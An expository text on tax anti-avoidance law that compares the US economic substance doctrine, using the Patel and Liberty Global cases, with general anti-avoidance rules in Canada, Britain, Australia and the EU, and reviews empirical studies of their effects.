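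If the IRS doesn't object to the arrangement, the company ends up $9.2 million better off than if it had never tried. If the IRS rejects it, the company ends up $2.8 million worse off if it disclosed the arrangement, or $4.8 million worse off if it didn't and owes the 40% penalty. Leaving aside interest and legal costs, the company gains on average when the chance of losing is below about 77% with disclosure, or 66% without it. Not disclosing is the better choice only if it cuts the chance of losing by more than a seventh. So even with a 40% penalty, the arrangement can still be worth the risk for a company that expects the IRS to overlook it.

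The IRS at first used the doctrine sparingly and required an executive's approval before its staff could raise it. It dropped that requirement in 2022 and appears to have disallowed more tax benefits under the doctrine since then, according to the consultancy Crowe in *Codified Economic Substance*.

### When is the doctrine "relevant"?

Section 7701(o) covers only a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". Congress did not define "relevant". It told courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant "in the same manner as if this subsection had never been ...", which means relying on the older cases. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that this gives little guidance.

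Some transactions were left out because the tax code offers many choices that people are supposed to make for tax reasons. A company that builds a wind farm to get a tax credit may have no other motive, and Congress would not want a judge to deny the credit for that reason. A House committee report on the bill said that the doctrine does not apply to every transaction and listed basic business transactions as examples, but the statute itself does not include the list.

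Since a taxpayer inside the doctrine's scope has no reasonable-cause defence, a doubt about where that scope ends is expensive.

### *Patel* and the surgeon's insurance companies

The Tax Court first considered the question in *Patel*, which it decided in November 2025. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas who owned several medical businesses, set up two small insurance companies called Magellan and Plymouth. An insurer could choose to pay tax only on its investment income if it collected no more than $1.2 million a year in premiums, a limit later raised to $2.2 million. Patel's businesses could therefore deduct the premiums they paid without his insurers owing tax on them.

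The businesses paid these insurers just over $4.5 million over the years in dispute. They also kept their policies with ordinary insurers, which covered many of the same risks for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Patel's assistant asked in an email what "the max" they could pay in was, and the actuary changed the premiums on request. About half of each premium went into a pool shared with other small insurers, and much of it came back within a year.

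The court had already ruled in 2024 that this was not insurance and had disallowed the deductions. Only the penalties remained to be decided, and the harshest depended on the economic substance doctrine. The judges held unanimously that a court must first find the doctrine relevant, and that this finding is separate from the two-part test. Jones wrote that "Congress could hardly have been clearer". If the finding were not separate, the word "relevant" would add nothing to the statute.

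To make the finding, the court looked for similar earlier cases and found several about insurance. In the closest, *Malone & Hyde* (1995), a company had deducted premiums that ended up with its own Bermuda insurer, which had only $120,000 of capital and depended on its parent's guarantee. The court found this similarity enough to make the doctrine relevant. Patel argued that Congress had deliberately encouraged small insurers, but the court saw no encouragement to deduct premiums for something that was not insurance.

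The arrangement then failed both parts. The money had largely moved in a circle, and that alone would have decided the case. On the question of purpose, the court noted that Patel's advisers wrote the business plan for Magellan after he had decided to create it. He also said a malpractice incident was one of his reasons, yet he never moved his malpractice cover to his own insurers. The court upheld about $397,000 in penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Doctor Liable for Tax Penalties for Denied Micro-Captive Program* (2025), including the 40% rate for two years in which he did not disclose on his returns how the money moved.

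The relevance requirement in *Patel* is a real threshold, but it may exclude few transactions. The court also counted cases that the taxpayer had won, so relevance depends on whether courts have applied the doctrine to similar transactions, not on the outcome. The court has since applied the requirement to other small insurers, in a case about Royalty Management that Federal Tax Procedure (2026) discussed in March and in one about Curtis Kadau, who owned a metal-coating business. Kadau's side did not dispute relevance. The court approved a penalty of 40% of his unpaid tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026).

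### Project Soy

In the other leading case, the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the taxpayer accepted that it failed both parts of the test and disputed only whether the test was relevant.

In 2017, Congress changed the law to let American companies deduct dividends from foreign subsidiaries, but required the companies to pay tax each year on many of the subsidiaries' earnings. The district court found that Congress meant only earnings exempt from the yearly tax to support the deduction. The rules did not fully achieve this, because only an American shareholder who still owned the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year owed the yearly tax.

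Liberty Global, Inc. is an American telecommunications company that had a British parent at the time. Through other companies, it owned 56.6% of a Belgian holding company, Telenet Group Holding. The holding company owned a finance company and Telenet Group, which ran the business and had borrowed money from the finance company. American tax law treated all three as a single company, so it ignored any debts between them.

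The company's tax staff and advisers went through sixteen versions of a plan they called Project Soy. The final version had four steps, which the companies carried out within four days in December 2018:

1. Telenet Group used a procedure in Belgian company law to cut the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion. This gave the holding company a claim against it.
2. The holding company bought the finance company from Telenet Group for $4, so that the finance company's loans to Telenet Group counted as its own.
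3. Telenet Group replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and debt-like shares, and changed its legal form so that American tax law treated it as a separate company. Debts that the law had ignored now existed for tax purposes, and the holding company had to record a gain as if it had exchanged the business for them and for new shares.
4. Liberty Global's subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note, at a gain of $2.4 billion.

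By the district court's count, the first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes, although Telenet had done no additional business. The dissenting judge put the gain in the third step at $4.6 billion. The law treats the gain on selling a foreign subsidiary as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings, so all $2.4 billion of the gain on the sale became a dividend that Liberty Global could deduct in full. Because the sale took place on 28 December, three days before the end of the tax year, the company owed no yearly tax on the earnings either.

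The Treasury tried to close the gap in 2019 with a regulation that applied retroactively to 2018. Liberty Global at first followed the regulation, then filed an amended return without applying it and sued for a refund of close to $110 million. In 2022 the district court struck the regulation down because the Treasury had issued it without the required public notice and comment. The government then had to rely on the economic substance doctrine.

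Liberty Global admitted that each of the first three steps "did not change, in a meaningful way" its economic position and served no substantial non-tax purpose. It also admitted that it would probably not have taken them without the fourth. It argued only that the test did not apply, because the steps were basic business transactions such as forming a company or choosing its legal form.

### The majority and the dissent

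Liberty Global lost by two votes to one on 21 April 2026. Judge Murphy, for the majority, held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers mechanically use the tax code to get a benefit Congress did not intend. American courts have disregarded transactions that obey the literal code since *Gregory*, and section 7701(o) defines the doctrine as the one those courts developed. A taxpayer therefore cannot escape it by showing that it followed the literal code. Murphy accepted that Congress can choose to reward a transaction without economic substance, as it did for the export companies in *Summa Holdings*, but Liberty Global never argued that Congress had chosen to do so here.

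He also refused to examine the steps one at a time. The statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions, and the company had designed Project Soy as a whole. He reasoned that if one ordinary step were enough to exempt a scheme, tax lawyers would soon add one to every scheme.

Judge Eid dissented. She thought the majority had left the word "relevant" without any meaning of its own and had given the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it disliked. No court had used the word in this sense before 2010, so she looked for what the older cases had in common. She found that the tax benefit in each case depended on a word about economic facts. The question in *Gregory* was whether there had been a "reorganization", in *Knetsch* whether there was "indebtedness", and in *Frank Lyon* who was the owner. In her view, the doctrine helps judges interpret words like these and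 does not apply where a provision simply offers a choice.

Eid applied this to each step, arguing that neither the choice of a company's legal form nor the choice of when to sell depends on economic facts. She relied on *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a savings association claim real losses from an exchange it had made purely to claim them. Her most telling point was that the government called the earnings "artificial" but admitted it would have taxed them if Liberty Global had still owned the company on 31 December. She did not see how earnings could be artificial on the 28th and real three days later. She thought that if Congress had left a gap by mistake, Congress should fix it.

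The point about the date is a good answer to the word "artificial", but a weaker one to the majority's reasoning, which depends on the link between the deduction and the yearly tax. Liberty Global took the deduction and avoided the tax that was meant to go with it. The majority's approach also gives the word "relevant" some effect, since it exempts benefits that Congress intended. But it requires judges to work out what Congress intended from a very complicated statute. That was fairly easy here because the company did not contest the point. It would be much harder if a taxpayer had a plausible account of what Congress wanted.

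Much also depended on what the judges counted as the transaction. Project Soy as a whole was a tax scheme, but its individual steps were a handful of corporate formalities and a sale. Rosenberg (2019), in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, had already warned that how the transaction is defined can decide a case, and that the 2010 statute left the IRS and the courts as free to define it as before.

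### After the rulings

Lawyers disagreed about the Tenth Circuit's decision. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure, 2026) defended the majority, while the law firm Davis Polk thought the ruling gave no meaningful guidance and was in tension with *Patel*. *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reported that a taxpayers' group expected the IRS to use the doctrine more aggressively.

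On 5 June 2026, Liberty Global petitioned for a rehearing, if possible before all the Tenth Circuit's active judges. Business groups supported the petition, arguing that the majority had exposed routine transactions to challenge (Crowell & Moring, *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*). The court refused on 17 August, with only three of its twelve active judges voting to rehear the case (Tenth Circuit order, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). The company's remaining route was the Supreme Court.

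Eid dissented again, citing *Patel* but not mentioning any appeal in that case, which would go to the Fifth Circuit. If that court agreed with *Patel* and required a separate finding of relevance, the outcome of some cases could again depend on which circuit hears them, this time because the circuits would differ on when the test applies.

### A two-part test for the vendor's score

In variant C of the dismissal example, the firm buys its score from an outside vendor. If the legislature had added a test modelled on section 7701(o), the firm could rely on the purchase only if the purchase meaningfully changed how dismissals were decided and the firm had a substantial purpose for it besides getting around the statute.

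The firm might pass the purpose part easily, because the vendor's software was cheaper. It would probably fail the effects part if managers still confirmed the same list in 40 seconds each. A test that required both parts would therefore catch a firm with ordinary commercial reasons for the purchase, but a test that required only one would not.

The firm's lawyers would then argue, as Liberty Global did, that the test does not apply. They could say that the legislature left firms free to buy software, much as the tax code leaves companies free to choose their legal form. A judge who followed Murphy would ask whether the legislature meant to allow dismissals made this way, and would probably look at the whole process from score to letter. A judge who followed Eid would ask whether the statute depends on a word about facts. "Decide" looks like such a word, but she might examine the purchase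 of the software separately from the managers' confirmations, and buying software is ordinary.

*Patel* would be the least helpful model for a new limit on AI decisions. The Tax Court could draw on ninety years of cases to decide whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant, but a new limit would have no earlier cases. Legislators who wanted a two-part test would need to specify which decisions it covers and whether courts should apply it to each step or to the process as a whole.

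## General anti-avoidance rules

Many countries other than the United States have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) that makes the aim of the law an explicit part of the test. A typical GAAR has four elements:

1. The taxpayer gets a tax benefit, such as an extra deduction or a lower rate.
2. Tax was an important enough reason for the arrangement.
3. The result defeats the aim of the provisions that the taxpayer relied on.
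4. The tax authority recomputes the tax so that the benefit disappears.

Suppose a company would ordinarily owe $10 million in tax but owes only $2 million after it moves a subsidiary to another region, a benefit of $8 million. The general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) would not apply if the company moved for cheaper premises and hardly thought about tax. It also would not apply if the legislature had offered lower taxes to attract companies to that region, because the result would fit the law's aim. Otherwise, the tax authority can charge the $8 million.

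Countries differ on how strong the tax motive must be and how judges should identify a law's aim. Australia mostly does not require judges to identify that aim and relies instead on a stricter test of motive.

### Canada and the aim of the provision

Canada's general anti-avoidance rule is section 245 of the *Income Tax Act* (Government of Canada, 1985). Once a court has found a tax benefit and a tax purpose, it decides whether the transaction was abusive. According to the law firm BLG (2023), the court first works out the "object, spirit and purpose" of the provisions involved, then asks whether the transaction frustrated that purpose.

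In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), a mortgage lender bought trailers for about $120 million, mostly with borrowed money, and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. The seller kept using the trailers, and money on deposit covered the rent, so the lender took very little risk. It claimed depreciation on the full price. The government argued that Parliament meant this deduction for people who bear a real economic cost. The judges unanimously disagreed because they read "cost" in these provisions as the price paid. They also held that the government must identify the statutory purpose that a transaction frustrates, and that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear.

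The taxpayer lost in *Copthorne Holdings v. Canada* (2011), which concerned paid-up capital, roughly the money shareholders have put into a company. A company can return this money to them tax-free. When a parent merges with its subsidiary, the Act cancels the subsidiary's paid-up capital, since the parent's investment would otherwise count twice. Copthorne's group first sold the subsidiary to Copthorne's own parent, making the two companies sisters, and then merged them. This preserved about $67 million of paid-up capital, which the group later used to pay a foreign shareholder without withholding tax. No provision forbade the sale, but the Court found that the Act was meant to prevent this double counting.

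The Supreme Court of Canada (2023) went further in *Deans Knight*. A Canadian company can deduct old losses from later income, but it largely loses this right when somebody else acquires control, which normally means a majority of the votes. Forbes, a drug company, had large unused losses. Matco, an investment firm, agreed to buy a debenture that it could convert into 35% of Forbes's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares. The contract also restricted what Forbes's directors could do without Matco's consent. Matco then found a new business for Forbes, which raised $100 million from investors and used the old losses to reduce its taxable income.

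Matco never held a majority of the votes. The Tax Court found no abuse, but the Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC finds company committed abusive tax avoidance*. The Supreme Court ruled against the company by seven votes to one. It reasoned that Parliament wanted to stop outsiders from taking over a company for its losses, and that Matco had obtained the functional equivalent of control by contract. Justice Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes. A court judging the 40-second dismissals would need a distinction similar to the majority's distinction between formal and effective control.

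The result can depend on how broadly a judge states the purpose. DAC Investment Holdings, an Ontario company, moved its legal home to the British Virgin Islands before selling shares at a gain. The move ended its status as a "Canadian-controlled private corporation", so it escaped an extra tax on investment income. It also gave up a favourable rate on business income and some refunds (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026). The Tax Court decided that the move was not abusive, in a 57-page analysis (Blakes, *The First Five FCA Tax Decisions of 2026*, 2026). The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 20 February 2026 (Karlin and Brar, *Federal Court of Appeal Reverses Tax Court and Applies GAAR*, 2026).

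If Parliament wanted the extra tax to fall only on companies in that category, a company that leaves the category does nothing abusive. But if Parliament wanted to stop Canadians from deferring tax through private companies in general, leaving the category only on paper defeats that purpose. The appeal court did not choose between these readings because it found abuse even on the narrower one. Aird & Berlis' *Federal Court of Appeal Applies GAAR to CCPC Planning* (2026) comments that the same facts can produce opposite outcomes depending on how the judge words the purpose.

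The government still has to identify the purpose that a transaction defeats. In November 2025 it lost an appeal about Quebecor, whose related companies had shifted losses among themselves. The companies had plainly avoided a rule that limits losses, but the government's lawyers expressly declined to argue that this was abusive. Mondaq reports that the court would not accept a general sense of unfairness in place of that argument.

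### Canada's 2024 amendments

Canada's *Bill C-59* (2024) rewrote parts of section 245, mostly to the government's advantage. Under the older text, a transaction fell outside the rule if the taxpayer had arranged it "primarily for bona fide purposes" other than the tax benefit. It now falls outside only if one can reasonably conclude that the tax benefit was not one of the main purposes. A company with a strong business reason and an equally strong tax reason could have argued that it met the old test, but it would fail the new one.

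The amendments also give economic substance a formal role. If a transaction significantly lacks economic substance, the court must treat this as an important consideration that "tends to indicate" abuse. The Act lists three signs:

- The taxpayer's chances of profit and loss stay almost entirely the same.
- The expected tax benefit exceeds the expected return apart from tax.
- Almost the entire purpose was to get the tax benefit.

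An earlier draft would have presumed abuse in such cases unless the taxpayer proved otherwise, but the government dropped that idea, according to Investment Executive.

Canada's comparison of the return with the tax benefit can count against deals that might pass the American profit test. Suppose an arrangement is expected to earn $6 million before tax and save $10 million in tax. An American court might well consider a profit of 60% of the tax benefit "substantial". In Canada, the comparison would count against the taxpayer because the benefit exceeds the return, though the taxpayer could still win by showing that Parliament intended the benefit. The lender in *Canada Trustco* took so little risk that its case would probably have been harder to win under the new text.

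There is now a penalty as well, which is 25% of the additional tax, less any penalty for a false statement about the same transaction. For the company that saved $8 million, it would normally be

$$8 \times 25\% = 2 \text{ million dollars}$$

The company can avoid the penalty by reporting the transaction to the tax authority under the disclosure rules. It is also exempt if it reasonably relied on published guidance or court decisions about an identical or almost identical transaction. An American taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance cannot avoid a penalty in either way. The amendments also give the tax authority three more years to reassess some transactions. Most apply to transactions after 2023, but the penalty applies only from 20 June 2024 (EY, 2024).

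### Britain's double reasonableness test

Britain's version, the general anti-abuse rule, is deliberately narrow. HMRC (2018), the British tax authority, traces it to a study group that the barrister Graham Aaronson led from December 2010. According to *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (Hatjantonas, 2012), Aaronson wanted to exempt anything one could reasonably regard as a reasonable exercise of the choices the tax Acts offer.

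The *Finance Act 2013* kept the idea with different wording. Its rule applies only if it would be reasonable to conclude that obtaining a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of an arrangement. Such an arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must therefore also ask whether somebody else could reasonably think it reasonable, and if so, the taxpayer wins.

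Under the Act, the judge must consider whether the arrangement's results fit the principles and policy behind the provisions, whether it includes contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it exploits a shortcoming in the law. A tax loss much larger than the economic loss may indicate abuse, unless Parliament expected that result. If the arrangement follows an established practice that HMRC had already accepted, that may indicate it is not abusive. If it is abusive, HMRC makes whatever adjustments are "just and reasonable", and other people whose tax the arrangement affected can claim matching relief.

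HMRC generally has to refer an arrangement to an outside panel of experts before it can cancel the tax advantage. According to the government page *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, the panel is independent, although HMRC's commissioners appoint its members. It also approves HMRC's guidance on the rule. Three members give an opinion on each case. A tribunal must take the opinion into account but does not have to follow it.

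On 30 January 2026 the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) issued an opinion on the case of a man who owned almost all of an investment company and was its only employee and director. A few days before he died in 2014, he gave his shares to a trust for the company's employees, because gifts to such trusts can be exempt from inheritance tax. After his death, three of his grandchildren became employees. The company later paid dividends to family members who held shares directly but, as far as the panel could tell, not to the trust.

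The family's representatives said he had simply used a relief that Parliament offered. They also argued that the exemption was clearly worded, so nobody needed to read the parliamentary debates. The panel disagreed, since the 2013 Act requires it to consider policy. It found a 1978 debate in which a minister worried that a family could use an employee trust as a "tax-free money box". From this and other official papers, it concluded that the exemption was not meant to benefit families, except through payments taxed as income.

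The panel also looked for evidence of what the man had wanted for the company, such as a plan to hire more staff. Neither side had offered any, so the panel concluded there was none. It decided the arrangement was not a reasonable course of action. Since the panel does not investigate facts, a taxpayer with a good business reason has to record that reason and submit it. The panel had much better evidence of Parliament's aim than of the man's, partly because a minister had discussed this risk.

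Most of the panel's cases have involved less subtle schemes. The British magazine Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees or directors. HMRC had applied these opinions in over 3,700 notices, a high number mostly because many people buy the same marketed scheme. By April 2019 every opinion had favoured HMRC, although Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* mentions one on when arrangements may not be abusive. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) also concerns disguised pay, and the panel again found the arrangements unreasonable.

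Tax Adviser complained that easy cases give little guidance to somebody with a borderline one. The penalty can reach 60%. Tribunals had added little guidance by then. Tax Journal's *GAAR opinions appeals* reports that HMRC first relied on a panel opinion before a tribunal in *Wired Orthodontics* (2023), ten years after the rule began.

### Australia's alternative scheme

Australia's rule, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, applies if someone who entered into or carried out a scheme did so for the dominant purpose of getting a taxpayer a tax benefit. The High Court has described a dominant purpose as the "ruling, prevailing, or most influential" one. The purpose can be an adviser's rather than the taxpayer's.

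Judges do not try to read anybody's mind. They infer the purpose from eight listed matters:

- how people carried out the scheme
- its form and substance
- its timing and duration
- the tax result
- changes in the taxpayer's finances
- changes in the finances of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequences
- the connections between the people involved

In *Hart* (2004), a couple took out a loan to buy a new home and refinance their old one, which they rented out. They could deduct interest only on the rental part. The loan applied all their repayments to the home part first, while unpaid interest built up on the rental part and increased their deductions. The couple borrowed because they needed the money, but the High Court found that only tax explained the unusual split of the repayments, and the tax authority could cancel the extra deductions.

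Under Part IVA, a court measures a tax benefit by comparing the tax owed under the scheme with the tax the person would have owed, or might reasonably be expected to have owed, without it. The comparison was easy in the couple's case, because they could have taken an ordinary loan for the same amount.

Other taxpayers exploited this comparison by arguing that they would have owed so much tax on the ordinary route that they would have postponed or abandoned the deal. If a court agreed, there was no benefit to cancel, because without the scheme there would have been nothing to tax. The argument became more believable as the tax saving grew. A company called RCI won with such an argument in 2011.

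Parliament changed the comparison in 2013. A court can now either remove the scheme and apply the tax law to whatever else happened, or construct a "reasonable alternative" to the scheme, paying particular attention to the scheme's substance and its non-tax results. When judging whether an alternative is reasonable, the court must ignore the tax that the alternative would have cost, so a taxpayer can no longer argue that tax made an otherwise sensible alternative too expensive.

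The amendment did not make it easy to find an alternative, as the High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025) shows. PepsiCo and a related American company let an Australian bottler use their trademarks and other intellectual property. The agreements mentioned no royalty, and the bottler paid only for drink concentrate, which it bought from a PepsiCo subsidiary in Australia. If it had paid royalties to the American companies, they would have owed Australian withholding tax.

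The tax authority argued that part of the concentrate price was really a royalty. Failing that, it wanted to charge the diverted profits tax, which Australia aims at large multinationals. This tax is also in Part IVA and uses the same comparison, but reducing tax needs to be only one of the scheme's principal purposes. For the comparison, the authority proposed alternative agreements in which the bottler's payments expressly covered the intellectual property as well as the concentrate.

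The size of any tax benefit depends on what the companies would otherwise have done. Suppose a bottler pays $100 million for concentrate. If the companies would otherwise have called $20 million of this a royalty, the benefit is the withholding tax on $20 million. If they would have called $5 million a royalty, the benefit is the tax on $5 million. If they would have signed the same agreement anyway, there is no benefit.

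The trial judge ruled for the tax authority, but a majority of the Full Federal Court reversed that decision (TPcases' *Australia vs PepsiCo Inc., August 2025, High Court, Case [2025] HCA 30* (2025)). In August 2025 the High Court ruled for PepsiCo by four votes to three. According to EY (2025), all seven judges agreed that no withholding tax was due, because the American companies had not received or earned the payments. They split over whether the price included a royalty and whether the diverted profits tax applied. The majority saw the deal as a wider exchange of promises, in which the bottler agreed to make and sell the drinks as well as pay for the concentrate. *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* (Pasialis and Wang, 2025) explains that the authority's case on the diverted profits tax failed because it had no reasonable alternative to the deal.

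The judges had the signed agreements and knew what the bottler had paid, but they disagreed about what two large companies might reasonably have signed instead.

### The EU directive and tax treaties

The European Union's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 requires every member state to have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) for corporate tax. The state must ignore an arrangement if a main purpose was to obtain a tax advantage, the advantage defeats the aim of the tax law, and the arrangement is not "genuine". An arrangement is genuine to the extent that it has "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". The state then calculates the tax under its own law without the arrangement.

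In *Nordcurrent* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted very similar wording in an older directive on dividends between parent companies and subsidiaries. Lithuania had refused to exempt dividends that a Lithuanian company received from a British subsidiary because it considered the subsidiary artificial. The court held that, to refuse the exemption, the authorities also had to establish that the parent had gained a tax advantage that defeated the directive's aim.

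Tax treaties have a similar rule called the principal purpose test, which the OECD developed to stop "treaty shopping", such as when a company sends dividends to its foreign owner through a third country that has a more generous treaty. The company loses the treaty benefit if one can reasonably conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement, unless the company shows that granting the benefit would fit the treaty's aim. So when the aim is unclear, the company is likely to lose, while a Canadian taxpayer in the same position gets the benefit of the doubt under *Canada Trustco*.

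*The Effectiveness of General Anti-Avoidance Rules* (Baerentzen, 2022) discusses the facts that suggest abuse in European cases. An intermediate company may pass on dividends as soon as it receives them, have no staff or premises, or have contracts that prevent it from using the money. Such a company formally owns the income but does not control where it goes.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Whose purpose counts | How strong it must be | Comparison with an alternative |
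|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 245 | The transaction's planners, and Parliament | One of the main purposes | Sometimes, to find the benefit |
| Britain, 2013 rule | The arrangement's planners, and Parliament | The main purpose or one of them | No set method, but often needed to adjust the tax |
| Australia, Part IVA | Anyone who entered into or carried out the scheme | Dominant | Always, to find the benefit |
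| EU directive | The arrangement's planners, and the legislature | The main purpose or one of them | Mainly to recalculate the tax |
| Treaty principal purpose test | The arrangement's planners, and the treaty partners | One of the principal purposes | Optional, to restore a benefit |

Under every one of these rules, judges can infer the planners' purpose from the facts, so an executive cannot avoid them simply by testifying to a business motive. The rules differ more in whether the legislature's purpose also matters. Part IVA does not require a separate finding that a scheme defeats the aim of the law. It protects some choices that the tax Act expressly offers, but otherwise courts must rely on the dominant purpose requirement to separate ordinary planning from abuse.

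Suppose a company moves a subsidiary abroad partly for cheaper staff and partly for lower tax, and neither reason clearly outweighs the other. Tax is not the dominant purpose, so Part IVA would not apply. Under the other four rules, tax is probably one of the main or principal purposes, so the next question is whether the result defeats the aim of the law. With a low purpose threshold, the outcome therefore depends more on the answer to that question. If the legislature never explained what a provision was for, a strict test of the planners' motives may be easier to apply.

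Whether a court needs an alternative transaction for comparison also depends on the kind of tax benefit. In *Canada Trustco*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a deduction is clearly a tax benefit, but that other benefits can be identified only by comparing the transaction with another one. In *Copthorne*, it compared the merger of the sister companies with a direct merger of parent and subsidiary, which would have cancelled the $67 million.

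Even if a rule can apply without this comparison, someone may need it later to recompute the tax. The international convention that added the principal purpose test to many treaties includes an optional clause for this. If both countries adopt the clause, a company that loses a treaty benefit can ask the tax authority to restore that benefit, or grant a different one, by showing that it would have qualified without the arrangement.

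## What the tax doctrines have achieved against avoidance

Companies tend to report higher tax rates after their country adopts or strengthens a GAAR. The increase was a few percentage points in the broadest comparison so far. Researchers have not shown how much of it comes from companies abandoning abusive schemes and how much from companies giving up lawful planning to be safe. Court records are even harder to interpret, partly because the government can collect money through settlements before appeals courts rule. In the United States, it collected billions of dollars this way from one tax shelter.

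### Tax rates before and after a GAAR

Researchers usually measure avoidance by a company's effective tax rate, which is its tax expense divided by its pre-tax profit. A company with $100 million in pre-tax profit and $22 million in tax expense has an effective rate of 22%. If the statutory rate is 30%, the eight-point gap may be due to avoidance, but it may also be due to tax breaks that the legislature intended.

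Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, studied how companies' tax avoidance changed when countries enacted or strengthened a GAAR. They gave each reform its own comparison group over the same years (a "stacked difference-in-differences" design) to avoid mistaking a worldwide trend for an effect of the reform. Avoidance fell significantly among both domestic and multinational companies. It fell most among companies that had avoided the most tax beforehand, and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

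A draft of *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2020) estimates the size of these effects, though with a simpler design. It covers 133,783 company-years in 17 countries between 1998 and 2017 and leaves out the United States, whose companies would have dominated the sample. Effective tax rates were 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points higher after a country adopted a GAAR, depending on how Cowx and Kerr adjusted for changes in the statutory rate. A company with a profit of $100 million would have reported $2.1 million to $3.2 million more tax. Japan and China supplied 59% of the observations, but the result held without Japan.

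The draft also estimates that a GAAR raises a country's corporate tax revenue by about 0.65% of GDP, which is hard to reconcile with the company figures. The estimate equals almost a fifth of average corporate tax revenue in the 18 countries compared, while an extra two or three points on an average effective rate of 31% would raise revenue by only 7% to 10%. The national estimate probably includes the effects of other changes, such as reforms that governments passed around the same time.

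Adding up the coefficients in Cowx and Kerr's draft gives the following changes for different groups:

| Group | Change in effective tax rate after a GAAR |
|---|---|
| Companies that had avoided more tax than the national median | +7.5 points |
| Companies that had avoided less | −0.6 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Countries with weak tax enforcement beforehand | +4.2 points |
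| Countries with strong tax enforcement beforehand | +0.4 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Taxpayer bears the burden of proof | +4.1 points |
| Taxpayer and tax authority share the burden | +6.1 points |
| Tax authority bears the burden | −1.4 points |

The first two rows suggest that a GAAR changes the behaviour of heavy avoiders and leaves everyone else alone, but the way the draft groups companies could also produce this pattern. It sorts them by their tax rates in the three years before the reform, and some had low rates in those years only by chance, for instance because they were using up an old loss. Their rates would have risen again without a GAAR, and unusually high rates would have fallen. Suppose the GAAR raised every company's rate by 3.5 points, and this return to normal added four points for the first group and took four from the second. The first group's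 rate would rise by 7.5 points and the second's would fall by half a point, which is almost exactly what the draft reports.

The burden-of-proof result is plausible, since a company that has to prove its innocence has more to fear. But the draft assigns the burden by country, and Japan accounts for nearly three-quarters of the observations in which the tax authority bears it. The comparison is therefore largely between Japan and the other countries, and Japan differs from them in many other ways. The draft also counts a fairly narrow rule about corporate reorganizations as Japan's GAAR reform.

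In single-country studies, a GAAR's effect can be hard to separate from that of other reforms made at the same time. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 (2,585 company-years). China's GAAR took effect on 1 January 2008, and avoidance fell afterwards. They attribute the fall to strict new legislation and the consolidation of Chinese tax law, of which the GAAR was only one part. The same reform cut the main corporate tax rate from 33% to 25%, which also gave companies less reason to avoid tax. They also found that having a Big Four auditor, or directors with tax expertise, made less difference to avoidance once the GAAR was in force. The rule may partly have replaced checks that some companies already had.

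An OECD study by Johansson and colleagues (2017) scored countries on the strength of their anti-avoidance rules and found that multinationals shifted less profit out of countries with higher scores. The relationship was weaker when the score included GAARs and rules on controlled foreign companies, which tax a parent on some of its foreign subsidiaries' profits. One possible explanation, which Cowx and Kerr mention, is that a GAAR increases avoidance. A more mundane one is that the score runs from 0 to 6 without these rules and from 0 to 8 with them, so one point is a smaller share of the longer scale. Including them makes the estimated effect 36% smaller per point, but about 14% smaller over the whole scale. The score also records only whether a country has a GAAR, not how often officials use it.

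### What an effective tax rate misses

Companies can avoid tax without changing their effective tax rate. Suppose a company would ordinarily report a profit of $100 million and pay 25% tax. If it uses accounting choices to report only $80 million to both shareholders and the tax authority, it pays $20 million instead of $25 million, but its effective rate is still 25%.

This "conforming" avoidance appears to be common. George Mason University's *A clearer picture of corporate tax avoidance* (2025) describes a study of 112,980 companies in the EU between 2005 and 2020. When a country cut its tax rate by one percentage point, companies reported pre-tax profits about 1.1% higher than they otherwise would have, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies had been holding profits down. If a GAAR led companies to switch from elaborate schemes to less conspicuous accounting choices that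 lower reported profits, their effective rates could rise while they avoided as much tax as before.

A company can also have a low effective tax rate without intending to avoid tax. If it builds a factory for ordinary business reasons, it may get a large deduction it hardly thought about, leaving it with a tax rate like that of a company that bought a tax scheme. Dyreng, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Endogeneity and the economic consequences of tax avoidance*, warn that researchers who do not separate intentional from incidental avoidance risk drawing wrong conclusions.

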